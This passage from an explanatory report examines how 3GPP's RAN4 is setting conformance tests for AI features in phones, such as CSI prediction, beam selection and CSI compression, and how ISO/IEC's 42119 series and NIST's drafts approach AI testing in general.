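The last entry matters for phones because people carry them indoors and then back outside. In RAN1's fine-tuning set-up, companies test the updated model only on the new condition, so a model that adapted to an office but got worse on the street would still pass.

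Testing a model only in the conditions it was trained on can be sufficient if the network keeps a model for each condition and switches between them. The network then needs a monitor to detect when a phone's conditions change, and the monitor, like the model, can perform worse in conditions it was not trained on. In 3GPP's results, two sources trained a stand-in decoder in one scenario and used it to monitor performance in another. The share of its estimates within 0.02 of the true score was 1.77 to 37.42 per cent lower than for a stand-in trained in the scenario being monitored. Another source trained a monitor to estimate the score directly. With mixed training, it performed almost as well as one trained in the scenario being monitored.

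A phone does not have to pass any of these tests to go on sale. 3GPP defines AI model testing as part of training the model and says the term does not apply to conformance testing, so RAN4 has to decide separately which unfamiliar conditions a binding device test should contain.

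## How does a study become a pass-or-fail test for a device?

Within 3GPP, a group called RAN4 sets the performance that a phone must reach, and another group, RAN5, writes the procedure that laboratories follow to check it. RAN4 wrote in its August 2025 contribution to the AI study report that tests should be designed so that a device cannot pass "but perform poorly in the field".

This is a bigger risk with AI than with conventional methods. 3GPP publishes its test conditions, so a manufacturer can train a neural network on exactly those conditions. The network may then do well in the laboratory because it has learned the channels used there. A conventional algorithm has far fewer adjustable parameters, so it is less able to fit itself to the test conditions.

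### Several fixed tests or one that changes

RAN4 considered two goals for a test. The test could check that a particular AI model or function runs properly, perhaps by comparing it with a model written into the specification, or that the phone achieves a minimum gain under set conditions. According to 3GPP, one company proposed in 2024 to focus on the second goal and define several independent tests, each with its own surroundings, speed and equipment settings.

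The August 2025 text largely follows that approach. In a "static" test, the channel model and the signal-to-noise ratio stay the same, although the simulated signal still fluctuates. In a "non-static" test, conditions change while the phone is running, as when its owner walks out of a building. RAN4 made static tests the default and reserved non-static tests for uses that need them. To check generalisation, it would configure the phone once and run it through several static tests with different conditions.

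Static tests are easier to repeat, and a failure shows which condition caused it. But manufacturers know every condition in advance, and the tests don't show how a phone handles the change from one condition to another.

RAN4 also wanted performance outside the tested conditions not to be "significantly degraded", but it did not define the phrase. A 2024 proposal recorded by 3GPP would set the limit at the existing non-AI requirement. An AI feature could then lose its advantage in untested conditions, but it would still have to meet the standard for an ordinary phone. The August 2025 text leaves such limits to be decided later for each use. It makes simulated channels the default source of test data and allows field data to be used to check whether the simulations are reliable.

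### Measuring a phone against random choices

CSI prediction shows how these principles led to a numerical requirement. In Release 19, its model runs entirely in the phone, according to 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, so a laboratory can test it without a second company's model.

Part of a CSI report is the precoding matrix indicator (PMI), which tells the base station what antenna settings to use. 3GPP already tested conventional PMI reports by comparing them with random settings, and RAN4 adopted the same method for AI. The result is a ratio called γ (gamma):

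$$\gamma=\frac{t_{\mathrm{follow}}}{t_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

Here *t*<sub>follow</sub> is the data rate when the tester uses the settings that the phone recommends, and *t*<sub>random</sub> is the data rate when it ignores them. 3GPP gives the first half of the definition in an OPPO proposal from February 2025, and iTecSpec's *6.3.3 4RX requirements*, a copy of an existing conformance procedure, gives the second. The test has three steps:

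1. The tester follows the phone's recommendations and finds the signal-to-noise ratio at which the data rate reaches 90 per cent of its maximum.
2. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, the tester picks settings at random from a codebook, with a new choice in every time slot.
3. The tester divides the first data rate by the second. The phone passes if the result is at least the required γ.

Suppose the maximum is 100 megabits per second. Phone A reaches 90 with a fairly weak signal. Random settings deliver 40 at that signal strength, so phone A's γ is 2.25. Phone B predicts less well and needs a stronger signal to reach 90. The stronger signal also raises what random settings deliver to 48, so phone B's γ is about 1.9. Phone B would pass a requirement of 1.8 but fail one of 2.2.

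### From 1.8 to 2.2

RAN4 had little time to choose the requirement. In September 2025, 3GPP's draft *Status Report to TSG* put the performance work at 25 per cent complete, with a target date of March 2026. In October, RAN4 agreed to add a clause for the feature to TS 38.101-4, its specification of phone performance, as 3GPP's *WF on [116bis][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025) records.

At the November meeting in Dallas, companies still disagreed about how well prediction worked. According to 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [117][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025), OPPO thought this was probably because some companies' simulated channels were easier to predict than others', and suggested either discarding the results that differed most or building a shared dataset and rerunning the simulations. Vivo said RAN4 might need a reference AI model if the results could not be aligned.

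The group did none of these things. OPPO suggested taking the lowest result without removing outliers, and Apple accepted this. The final agreement added the condition that the lowest result had to be no worse than "sample and hold", meaning no prediction at all.

This rule avoided another round of simulations and an argument among members about whose figures to throw out. It also favours the companies that took part, since any that met the condition should pass with the model it simulated. But one weak submission could lower the requirement for everyone.

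3GPP already required a γ of 1.8 for conventional predicted reports at a similar speed, and OPPO proposed the same value for AI. By February 2026 Huawei had made the same proposal, as 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][131] NR_AIML_air_part1* (2026) shows. MediaTek's simulations pointed to a higher value. They covered two channels, TDL-A and TDL-C, under both FDD, where the phone and the base station transmit on separate frequencies, and TDD, where they take turns on one.

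| MediaTek's result | TDL-A | TDL-C |
|---|---|---|
| γ, against random settings | 3.1–3.4 | 2.3–2.9 |
| Gain from prediction in FDD | 4.2 dB | 3.3–3.5 dB |
| Gain from prediction in TDD | 1.6 dB | 1.2–1.3 dB |

The February meeting set γ at 2.2 for both FDD and TDD, according to 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026), a draft submitted for approval. The draft does not identify the simulation that produced the figure. MediaTek's lowest result was 2.3, so 2.2 is consistent with a rule based on the weakest acceptable result, though another company's result may have determined the figure. The number had to go through a change request before it became binding, and Apple had already drafted one for the new tests.

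Some of the increase from 1.8 to 2.2 may compensate for an easier test rather than hold AI to a stricter standard. OPPO noted that random settings, the comparator, performed rather poorly in the new test, which used 16 antenna ports and two layers. A poor comparator raises γ for every phone.

MediaTek also compared its predictor with a conventional report and found a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.4. If it measured both ratios at the same signal strength, the conventional report must have delivered at least 1.6 times, and perhaps as much as 2.8 times, the data rate of random settings. A phone that makes no predictions would need a stronger signal to reach 90 per cent, which would lower its γ. That γ might still be close to 2.2, particularly in TDD, where prediction gained less than 2 decibels.

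Ericsson's results raise the same doubt. In its November simulations, AI prediction beat the Release 16 codebook in most set-ups on TDL-A, but not in TDD with four receiving antennas, the TDD set-up RAN4 chose for its tests. Samsung found a gain in that set-up. RAN4 used the comparison with a non-predicting phone to choose the requirement, but the laboratory does not repeat that comparison, so a pass does not prove that a phone's AI prediction works better than no prediction.

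### The generalisation tests that survived

RAN4 had already agreed one FDD and one TDD test on the TDL-A channel model. In February it added a matching pair on TDL-C to check generalisation. All four tests use 16 antenna ports and a 20 Hz Doppler spread, which measures how fast the channel changes.

TDL stands for "tapped delay line", a model that represents a signal as a series of delayed echoes. The echoes are spread over about 30 nanoseconds in the TDL-A tests, equivalent to a 9-metre difference in path length, and over 300 nanoseconds, or 90 metres, in the TDL-C tests. MediaTek's lower ratios suggest that the TDL-C channel is harder.

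Members disagreed about whether a second channel was worth testing. Nokia said one was needed because all the earlier tests used the same model. MediaTek opposed the idea in November but by February was willing to accept it if companies' results agreed well enough. Apple objected that changing the channel model or the data rate "doesn't meaningfully test generalization".

Apple had a point, because both channels are public and a manufacturer can train on both before the test. Testing on both then shows no more than RAN1's study did with mixed training. But a phone tuned only to TDL-A might fail on the other channel, and a single test would not reveal that.

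A more serious gap is speed, the change that most often caused prediction models to fail in RAN1's study. All four binding tests use the same Doppler spread, which at 2 GHz corresponds to about 11 km/h. Prediction is easy at that speed. Huawei reported an SGCS above 0.99 at 20 Hz and 0.87 at 50 Hz for a single layer. Vivo's November results showed an accuracy of 0.99 at 20 Hz, 0.90 at 50 Hz and only 0.30 at 100 Hz, or about 54 km/h at 2 GHz. Training on all three speeds did not improve the accuracy of Vivo's model at 100 Hz.

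A 100 Hz test might therefore have been unusable, because hardly any phone could have passed it. A 50 Hz test looks more feasible. Qualcomm found that prediction was much more accurate than sample and hold at that speed, and that one model trained on three speeds did almost as well as a separate model for each.

Neither TDL channel includes the directions signals travel in. Müller, Hamilton and Baker (2026), who work for Nokia, explain that RAN4 uses TDL because it is simple and needs little computation, while RAN1 evaluates new techniques with spatial models in which signals leave the base station at several distinct angles. The angles matter because a CSI report is meant to help aim the signal. RAN1 therefore measured the benefits of prediction on a more detailed channel than the one RAN4 uses to test phones.

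RAN4 considered a spatial alternative, the clustered delay line (CDL). In August 2025, according to 3GPP, one company wanted more study of whether laboratories could repeat CDL tests, and proposed giving TDL priority in Release 19. Huawei opposed CDL for CSI prediction, and China Mobile suggested returning to it in a later release. Repeatability is a reasonable concern, but a simple channel that every laboratory can reproduce does not address the one about performance in the field.

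### Who checks the monitor?

After a phone passes a test, the manufacturer can update an AI model or add a new one, and the phone's surroundings can come to differ from the training data. In its August 2025 text, RAN4 considered two safeguards. It could require each update to be validated on the relevant hardware before the phone uses it, or require performance to be monitored in service and the feature switched off if performance deteriorates. RAN4 gave priority to monitoring, and 3GPP stated that "reliable and testable monitoring procedures can be established for all cases".

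In one form of monitoring for CSI prediction, the phone calculates two scores. SGCS1 compares the predicted channel with the channel the phone later measures, and SGCS2 compares the latest unpredicted report with that same measurement. If SGCS1 is higher than SGCS2, prediction is helping. The network can act on the scores, provided the phone calculates them correctly.

Companies proposed several ways to test this:

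- **Consistency.** Nokia wanted to hold the radio conditions constant and check that the phone's scores stayed stable. In an earlier version from Apple, 90 per cent of scores had to fall within a set range.
- **A minimum score.** Qualcomm and MediaTek suggested that the average SGCS1 should exceed a threshold.
- **A comparison of the two scores.** MediaTek proposed checking how often SGCS1 was higher than SGCS2, and Samsung proposed a minimum ratio between them.
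- **Extra reports.** Vivo wanted the phone to send additional, unpredicted CSI so that the tester could work out the true scores.

A phone that always reported 0.9, whatever the channel, would pass the first two tests. Qualcomm pointed out a different weakness in the ratio, which can be high even when both scores are poor. If SGCS1 is 0.10 and SGCS2 is 0.05, prediction looks twice as good as the alternative, although neither is useful. Vivo's proposal comes closest to an independent check, but it requires extra reports and still depends on what the phone measured.

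Qualcomm acknowledged that a tester "cannot truly estimate the accuracy" of the scores. In November 2025, Apple wanted both a consistency test and standard thresholds that would trigger a switch or a shutdown. In February it changed its position and opposed any accuracy requirement, because the scores depend on measurements inside the phone that nobody else can verify. It also argued that the γ test already validated prediction.

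RAN4 then agreed not to specify an accuracy metric for monitoring in Release 19, having already ruled out a requirement on monitoring delay in October. It adopted RAN1's table for converting SGCS values into the codes that phones send. Every phone will therefore report its scores in the same format, but 3GPP will not check that the scores are right. According to Ericsson, a phone can support CSI prediction without supporting this kind of monitoring.

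Apple's argument is sound for the day of the test, but it does not cover a later update or an unfamiliar street, the cases that led RAN4 to prioritise monitoring. A network can still monitor its own data rates and other ordinary measurements, as Huawei preferred. These would probably reveal a serious failure, though it would be harder to tell whether prediction caused it.

### Beam selection and positioning

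A phone could cheat on the beam test. If the tester always sends its beams in the same pattern, the phone could learn which beam is best. Qualcomm warned in November that under some scoring rules a phone could pass "without actual measurement" unless the tester randomised its beams. Xiaomi noted that if a phone reported both its prediction and the answer used to check it, the phone could make the two match.

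The channel can also be too predictable. Xiaomi found that with CDL-C, a spatial model with fixed angles, the best beam was nearly always one of a small group. In February, RAN4 agreed to add variety by turning the phone between measurements and calculating the result over all of them. A turn takes about a second, which is too long to do during a measurement. The phone will measure 8 beams and predict the best of 32.

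By then, only one company had compared the simplified test channel with the original. Its results indicated that phones could perform better in the test than in the field, though by an acceptable margin, according to 3GPP's *Rel-19 AI/ML ad-hoc meeting minutes* (2026). That is a mild form of the problem RAN4 set out to avoid. The group decided to wait for more results and settle the matter at its next meeting in April, which was after the target date for the performance work.

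The pass mark was also undecided. 3GPP records that RAN4 agreed on a formula in November for phones that report only the best beam. In at least *Y* per cent of cases, the chosen beam must be no more than *X* decibels weaker than the true best one. Both values were to come from simulations. Ericsson suggested about 1 decibel for *X*, and ZTE warned that if the margin was too large, any phone could pass.

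RAN4 planned a positioning test for phones that calculate their own location with AI. When Qualcomm asked in February why the test needed four cells instead of three, Ericsson replied that four would give better accuracy. Qualcomm pointed out that the test did not measure accuracy. Ericsson agreed that it covered only delay, which meant a phone could pass by promptly reporting the wrong location.

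Release 19 testing was much narrower than the study:

| Use of AI | What companies examined in the study | Release 19 test, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CSI prediction | Speeds from 10 to 120 km/h, against the latest report and conventional predictors | One Doppler spread and two channels, against random settings |
| Choosing the best beam now | Changes in surroundings, speed, antennas and measured beams | One simplified channel with the phone at several angles; pass mark undecided |
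| Predicting the best future beam | Accuracy at later moments | None |
| Positioning by the phone | Size of the location error | Time taken to report a location |

A conformance test has to cover less than a study because laboratories must run it on every new phone model. But the choice of what to leave out matters. For CSI prediction, RAN4 dropped the variable that had caused the worst failures, and for positioning, it dropped the quantity that users care about.

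### Testing half a model

For CSI compression, a laboratory cannot score the phone's encoder alone, because its output is a string of bits that means nothing without a matching decoder. If the score is poor, either half could be at fault. RAN4 therefore had to decide who should supply the decoder for the test, and 3GPP compares four options:

| Source of the test decoder | What the phone maker knows about it | Work for RAN4 | Main difficulty |
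|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phone maker | Everything | Low | Test equipment may have to run many different decoders |
| 2. Network vendor | Anything from nothing to everything | Low | Someone must show that the decoder is good enough for a sound phone to pass |
| 3. 3GPP, in full detail | Everything | Highest | Members must agree on an entire neural network |
| 4. Test equipment maker, following a 3GPP specification | Part of it | High | Different makers' decoders must give similar results |

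The first option is the easiest to pass because a phone maker could train the encoder and decoder together, which RAN1's study treated as the best case. Passing would be little evidence of how the phone works with another company's network. The second is closer to real use, but a phone could pass with one vendor's decoder and fail with another's. Under the third and fourth, every phone is tested with the same decoder or nearly the same one, but no operator has to use that decoder. The August 2025 comparison has a row for how likely each test decoder is to appear in real networks, but RAN4 left it blank for all four options.

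RAN4 focused its feasibility work on options 3 and 4. The trials with frozen decoders tested option 3. For option 4, companies built their own decoders from a shared encoder, then trained new encoders to work with those decoders. SGCS stayed within about 1.5 per cent of the average when everyone used the mixed dataset, and within about 3 per cent when phone makers trained on their own data but tested on the mixed set.

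These figures measure agreement between companies, not quality. RAN4 deliberately ignored the absolute scores because it had chosen the model's structure somewhat arbitrarily. All the decoders in the option 4 trials had the same structure. RAN4 concluded that option 4 can work if 3GPP fully specifies the structure and every test equipment maker uses the same dataset. Options 3 and 4 would then differ little except in who trains the decoder.

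A fixed test decoder may also favour certain encoder designs. Smaller transformer and convolutional encoders generally worked well with the frozen decoder Samsung had supplied, but many companies found that the simplest type, a multilayer perceptron, lost accuracy. Most of these companies got better results with the perceptron when the decoder had been trained with several kinds of encoder at once. Without such training, a manufacturer might choose an encoder because it suits the test, even if another would work better in its phones.

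In 2025, Rohde & Schwarz and Qualcomm demonstrated that a commercial tester can run the decoder for another company's encoder. But the two companies were working together, and a conformance test has to give a fair result for a manufacturer that has never worked with the maker of the test equipment.

### The Release 20 checkpoint

The radio plenary made part of the Release 20 work on compression conditional. RAN4 had to report by December 2025 on whether it could fully specify a reference encoder and decoder. The plenary also wanted advice from 3GPP's system groups on how companies might exchange model parameters or training data.

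RAN4 replied that option 3 was feasible and that the same decoder could serve as both the test decoder and the general reference model. 3GPP's *Moderator's summary for AI 9.3.1.3 AIML for NR air interface Phase 2* (2025) records a "general understanding" that the RAN4 checkpoint could be removed, but less support for removing the one that depended on the system groups. Huawei noted that members were still discussing which antenna and bandwidth settings the model should support, and that evaluations had not started. RAN4 therefore based its answer on the earlier feasibility study and an agreed list of steps, without a working Release 20 model.

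RAN4 went ahead with the model and was settling the details by May 2026. 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) shows that the group aimed to keep the encoder below 500,000 parameters and 8 million operations but had not set a limit for the decoder. Apple wanted a wider decoder, which raised average SGCS by 1.8 per cent in its simulations without adding work for the phone. Rohde & Schwarz asked for a decoder of moderate size so that it could keep using its existing test equipment. The capacity of current test equipment may therefore help determine the industry's reference model.

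The group also agreed on the size of the shared dataset. For each combination of scenario and equipment settings, every company would contribute 25,000 samples from simulated networks. It would add 10,000 samples from simple TDL channels at each of two signal-to-noise ratios. With two antenna sizes, this comes to about 800,000 network samples and 480,000 TDL samples per company. Vivo had wanted three-quarters of the data to come from network simulations, to protect performance in the field. The agreed numbers put that share at about 63 per cent, and much of the rest comes from the kind of channel RAN4 normally uses for testing.

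One-tenth of the data is for testing, which should show whether companies have implemented the model correctly. The tests cannot show how the model handles unfamiliar conditions, because the test data and training data come from the same simulations. RAN4 also plans to train the model for up to four layers but to set performance requirements for no more than two. Phones could therefore use compression with three or four layers without passing a performance test for it.

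## What have ISO/IEC and NIST settled about testing AI systems in general?

RAN4 could set a number for CSI prediction because it was testing one function in one kind of device. ISO/IEC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, are working on the much broader question of how to test AI systems of any kind, from chatbots to surgical robots. So far they have produced many procedures but much less agreement on how to measure these systems.

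A document about testing can fix up to six things:

- **Vocabulary:** what words like "testing" and "validation" mean.
- **Process:** the steps a tester goes through.
- **Documentation:** the records a tester keeps.
- **Test method:** the data, conditions and scoring.
- **Reference result:** the score that a known system should get under that method, so that a laboratory can check its own set-up.
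- **Pass mark:** the score a product must reach.

The Release 19 test of CSI prediction has a test method and a pass mark, while RAN1's study had much of a method but no reference result.

### The 42119 series

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, created the 42119 series, *Testing of AI*, in October 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records no objections and one abstention, by Germany. The series began with Parts 2 and 3. Part 3 was an existing project under a new number, and at the same meeting SC 42 extended its schedule by nine months, moving publication to July 2026. SC 42 added Parts 7 and 8 later.

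| Part | Subject | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Second draft, dated 2026; still a draft in August 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project since April 2025; no further stage by August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality, including safety, of systems that generate text | Approved project; the working group had a draft by June 2026 |

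All four are Technical Specifications, not full International Standards.

SC 42 has plans for most of the missing parts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) schedules a formal map of testing concepts (Part 4) within 12 months. An introduction (Part 1) and a document on machine-learning systems that stop learning before release (Part 5) would follow within 36 months. A document on systems that keep learning after release was at least five years away, although a single test is least informative for a system that keeps changing. The committee numbered that document Part 8, but Part 8 is now the document on generative systems.

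### Part 2 applies software testing to AI

Part 2 is a 34-page guide to using ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established set of software-testing standards, on AI systems. Suppose an airline wants to put a chatbot on its website. Under the procedure that ISO/IEC (2025) describes, its testers would:

1. Identify risks, such as the chatbot inventing a refund policy.
2. Estimate how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, then rank the risks.
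3. Decide how to treat each one. Testing is one option, but the airline could also accept the risk or transfer it, for example to an insurer.
4. For the risks they test, choose what to examine (the data, the model or the whole system) and how to design the test cases.
5. Run the tests and document them.

The general clauses contain three binding requirements. Testing must follow the 29119 process standard, records must follow the 29119 documentation standard, and testers must determine appropriate ways to treat the risks they identify. An auditor could check all of this from the airline's files. But the airline decides how often its chatbot is allowed to invent a policy, and it could accept that risk without testing for it.

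ISO/IEC also adds two levels of testing to those used for ordinary software. Data quality testing examines the data behind the model, and model testing checks that the model performs acceptably in its intended context. ISO/IEC says it is essential to repeat the model tests periodically after release, because performance can decline as the inputs change.

ISO/IEC requires test data to be separate from training data, so the airline could not test its chatbot on the conversations used to train it. But the airline could train the chatbot on half of last year's conversations and test it on the other half, which RAN1 would have called a matched test. That test would not show how well the chatbot generalises to a strike, a new language or a customer trying to trick it.

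### Why Part 3 has a second draft

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. Part 3 covers three verification and validation methods that complement testing: mathematical proof, simulation, and evaluation, which includes statistical analysis and benchmarking.

Its most technical clauses concern proof. Suppose an image classifier recognises a photo of a dog, and engineers want to prove that it still answers "dog" if the photo is slightly darker or lighter. In one method that ISO/IEC (2025) describes, they combine three conditions into a single formula:

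$$\Phi=\alpha\wedge\varphi_G\wedge\neg\beta$$

Here α limits the inputs to slightly darker or lighter versions of the photo, φ<sub>G</sub> describes the network's calculations, and ¬β means that the answer is *not* "dog". A program called a solver then looks for values that make all three true. If it finds some, they give a photo that the network gets wrong. If it shows that none exist, the engineers have proved the property for every photo in the range, which testing individual photos could not do.

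This kind of proof takes so much computation that methods for larger networks have to approximate. It also works only for properties that engineers can write as formulas, such as "slightly darker" but not "does not mislead customers."

National bodies voted on the first draft between 18 July and 12 September 2025. In October, ISO/IEC referred the text back to the committee instead of publishing it. The committee then produced a second draft, numbered 3.2 because it is the second version of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The project record doesn't include the vote count or the objections to the first draft.

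At least one passage in the first draft needed correcting, because it explains "soundness" and "completeness", two desirable properties of a verification method, in two conflicting ways. It first describes soundness loosely as identifying all valid behaviour and completeness as identifying all invalid behaviour. It then gives more precise definitions, under which a sound method never approves a false claim and a complete method approves every true one. A useless method that rejects every network would be complete but unsound under the loose descriptions, and sound but incomplete under the precise definitions. This is a serious flaw in a document meant to give engineers a common language, whether or not it influenced the vote.

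The ISO/IEC draft does not prescribe one approach for all AI systems. One annex, at most two pages long, covers benchmarking. Another covers calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers a model gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right. Both annexes are informative, so neither sets a score that systems must reach.

### Red teaming and benchmarking in Parts 7 and 8

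Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Part 7 will cover it for every type of AI. The scope that ISO/IEC registered in April 2025 includes terminology, risks and routes of attack, planning and carrying out an exercise, and reporting the findings. It mentions guidance and recommendations but not requirements.

Part 8 is narrower, covering only systems that take a written prompt and produce text, like the airline's chatbot, but its scope does include requirements. Singapore's proposal for it, circulated by ISO/IEC, describes current methods for assessing these systems as fragmented. According to the proposal, Parts 2 and 3 do not solve this problem because they cover all types of AI at a high level and give no specific guidance on systems with open-ended output.

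The proposal treats benchmarking and red teaming as complementary. A benchmark scores a system against a target chosen in advance, so every system can be asked the same questions. A red team adapts its prompts to what it discovers, so it can find failures that nobody thought to write a question about, but two teams will rarely run the same test. Each method can also inform the other. If a red team finds that the chatbot grants refunds to anyone who mentions a bereavement, the airline can write 200 fixed questions based on that failure and use them to test every later version.

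Part 8 covers only attacks made through prompts, so it leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to recover training data from the finished model. A chatbot could therefore do well under Part 8 and still be vulnerable to either.

When SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026, the government agencies behind the proposal said it would make results more reproducible and comparable (Ler, 2026, *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*). The proposal has the same aims but rules out specific quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with those aims. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 500. A tester who tries 100 random prompts has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers, while one who tries 2,000 has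 less than a 2 per cent chance. Both could follow the guidance, and the less thorough tester would probably report the better result.

The working group's draft may turn out stricter than the proposal. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the standard builds on Singapore's AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models.

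### MLCommons' part in the drafting

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, publishes the MLPerf benchmarks for computing performance and the AILuminate benchmarks for safety. SC 42 made it a formal liaison in October 2024, which lets it contribute to the technical work but not vote. MLCommons is helping to draft Part 8 and ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing AI management systems. It describes Part 8 as an attempt to settle what makes a benchmark useful.

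According to MLCommons, Parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons also announced that both parts had advanced to the publication stage, but Part 3 had not yet done so. Citing a benchmark as an example neither requires anyone to run it nor establishes what a good score would be.

MLCommons has useful experience because it has had to keep its own benchmarks practical as AI improves. But it also has a conflict of interest, since it is helping to define a good benchmark and people will judge its own benchmarks by that definition. The conflict is milder than it would be for a company selling a proprietary test, because MLCommons' benchmarks are open and, it argues, citing them spares small companies licensing fees. Other members still have reason to check that the criteria do not simply describe MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark.

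### NIST's Zero Drafts

NIST is trying to help standards bodies by doing some of their early work. In its Zero Drafts pilot, announced in March 2025, the agency chooses a topic with public input and publishes an outline. It then writes a full draft, revises it in response to comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The pilot covers two topics: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

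The TEVV draft would go first to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, SC 42's members can rewrite it as they see fit. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) says the agency expects to have no more influence at that point than any other contributor to a national body.

That document is the TEVV outline. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates its release to 29 July 2025. NIST planned five clauses and two appendices:

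| Section | Planned content |
|---|---|
| Clauses 1 and 2 | Scope and references |
| Clause 3 | Definitions |
| Clause 4 | How the main concepts relate, what each requires and where each falls short |
| Clause 5 | How an organisation sets objectives, funds the work, keeps assessors independent and responds to findings |
| Appendix 1 | Worked examples |
| Appendix 2 | A deliberately incomplete catalogue of methods |

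NIST uses evaluation as the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method of evaluation. If the airline's contract requires answers within two seconds, checking the response time is verification. Finding out whether the chatbot meets the airline's needs is validation. Scoring it on 1,000 set questions is testing, while interviewing passengers is evaluation but not testing.

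NIST intends to follow existing ISO/IEC definitions as closely as possible, but the outline already differs from the 42119 series on two of its most basic terms:

| Term | In the ISO/IEC series | In NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Any activities that help to discover or evaluate a system's properties | A strictly specified, repeatable way of determining measurable characteristics |
| Evaluation | In the first draft of Part 3, a set of methods that complements testing | The general term, which includes testing |

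ISO/IEC therefore counts an improvised red-teaming exercise as testing, but NIST probably does not. If the outline reaches SC 42, members will have to resolve this difference before they can share even a vocabulary.

### Why NIST declined to prescribe methods

NIST decided not to recommend specific test methods, mainly because they are changing too quickly. Its other reasons concern the systems themselves:

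- Testers often cannot examine the parts of an AI system separately, because the parts affect one another in unpredictable ways.
- The number of situations to test grows very quickly. Ten features that can each be on or off already give 1,024 combinations.
- Many results are only probabilities, and they can go out of date when the system or its surroundings change.
- Some goals are hard to turn into measurements. NIST thinks that certain disputed ethical questions may never be fully testable.

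NIST wants reports detailed enough to tell readers what the evaluators could and could not measure, how certain and generalisable the results are, and why the evaluators chose one objective over another. In RAN1's study, disclosure of this kind did not make companies' results comparable.

Industry groups welcomed the flexibility but asked for more substance. TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, wanted NIST to move red teaming from the appendix to the main text and make it a core step for high-risk systems. It also asked for a section on AI agents, guidance on monitoring systems after release, checks on the origin of models and data, and a common scale for the severity of flaws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made eight requests, all of which also appear in TechNet's letter of the same day, so the two letters are little evidence of how widely others share these views.

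The outline addressed monitoring a little more than TechNet suggested. NIST had written that some plans may need continuous evaluation or regular re-evaluation, but it did not make a general recommendation.

Unlike the Chamber, TechNet also asked for a library of mathematically defined metrics for different risks. It argued that calling a model "robust" or "fair" is not enough without a standard way to measure those qualities. ISO/IEC's drafting rules make much the same point. But TechNet wanted organisations to choose whichever metrics suited them, so two companies could both use the library and still publish scores that can't be compared.

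On 30 July 2026, a year after the TEVV outline appeared, NIST still listed only that outline for the topic, and there is no public sign that it has since released or submitted a full draft. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, says only that the agency was turning its outlines and the feedback into text. The documentation project moved faster. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the project's draft, published in July with templates for describing models and datasets, was the first the pilot had released.

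### NIST's more specific work on measurement

Outside the pilot, NIST went into more detail on measurement in NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models released in January 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the result. The draft recommends automated benchmarks for stable tasks whose answers a program can check, and describes them as less suitable for subjective or changing tasks.

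People often confuse a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions with its accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. In NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication from February, NIST distinguishes the two (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly, so its accuracy on those questions is 80 per cent. If they are a random sample of the questions that passengers might ask, its accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent, and a rival that scored 84 might not be better.

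NIST suggests a family of statistical models that can measure this uncertainty more precisely and reveal more about the benchmark's questions. This improves on reporting only a percentage, but the estimate covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it doesn't apply when a passenger asks something quite different.

In July 2026 NIST also launched a testing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST provides common data, metrics and scoring, and keeps the test data hidden so that developers cannot train on it. RAN4's published tests lack this protection. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and test models that handle both images and text. Developers learn how their models compare with others.

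Two further drafts from 2026 leave more to the evaluator. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method with which an organisation designs its own assessment. In late November, the agency also requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and "uplift" for how much AI improves what people can do.)

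### How far each document goes

| Document | Main subject | Test method | Reference result or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | Process and documentation | A range of techniques to choose from | Left to the tester |
| Part 3, first draft | Vocabulary and process | Several described, none prescribed for all systems | None |
| Part 7, planned | Process and documentation | Guidance on red teaming | None in its scope |
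| Part 8, planned | Process and documentation | Benchmarking and red teaming, without specific numbers | None in its scope |
| TEVV outline | Vocabulary and process | A catalogue in an appendix | None |
| NIST's documentation draft | Documentation | None | None |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis | A way to analyse scores, not to produce them | None |
| NIST's testing programme | Measurement | Common data, metrics and scoring | Comparative scores, but no pass mark |

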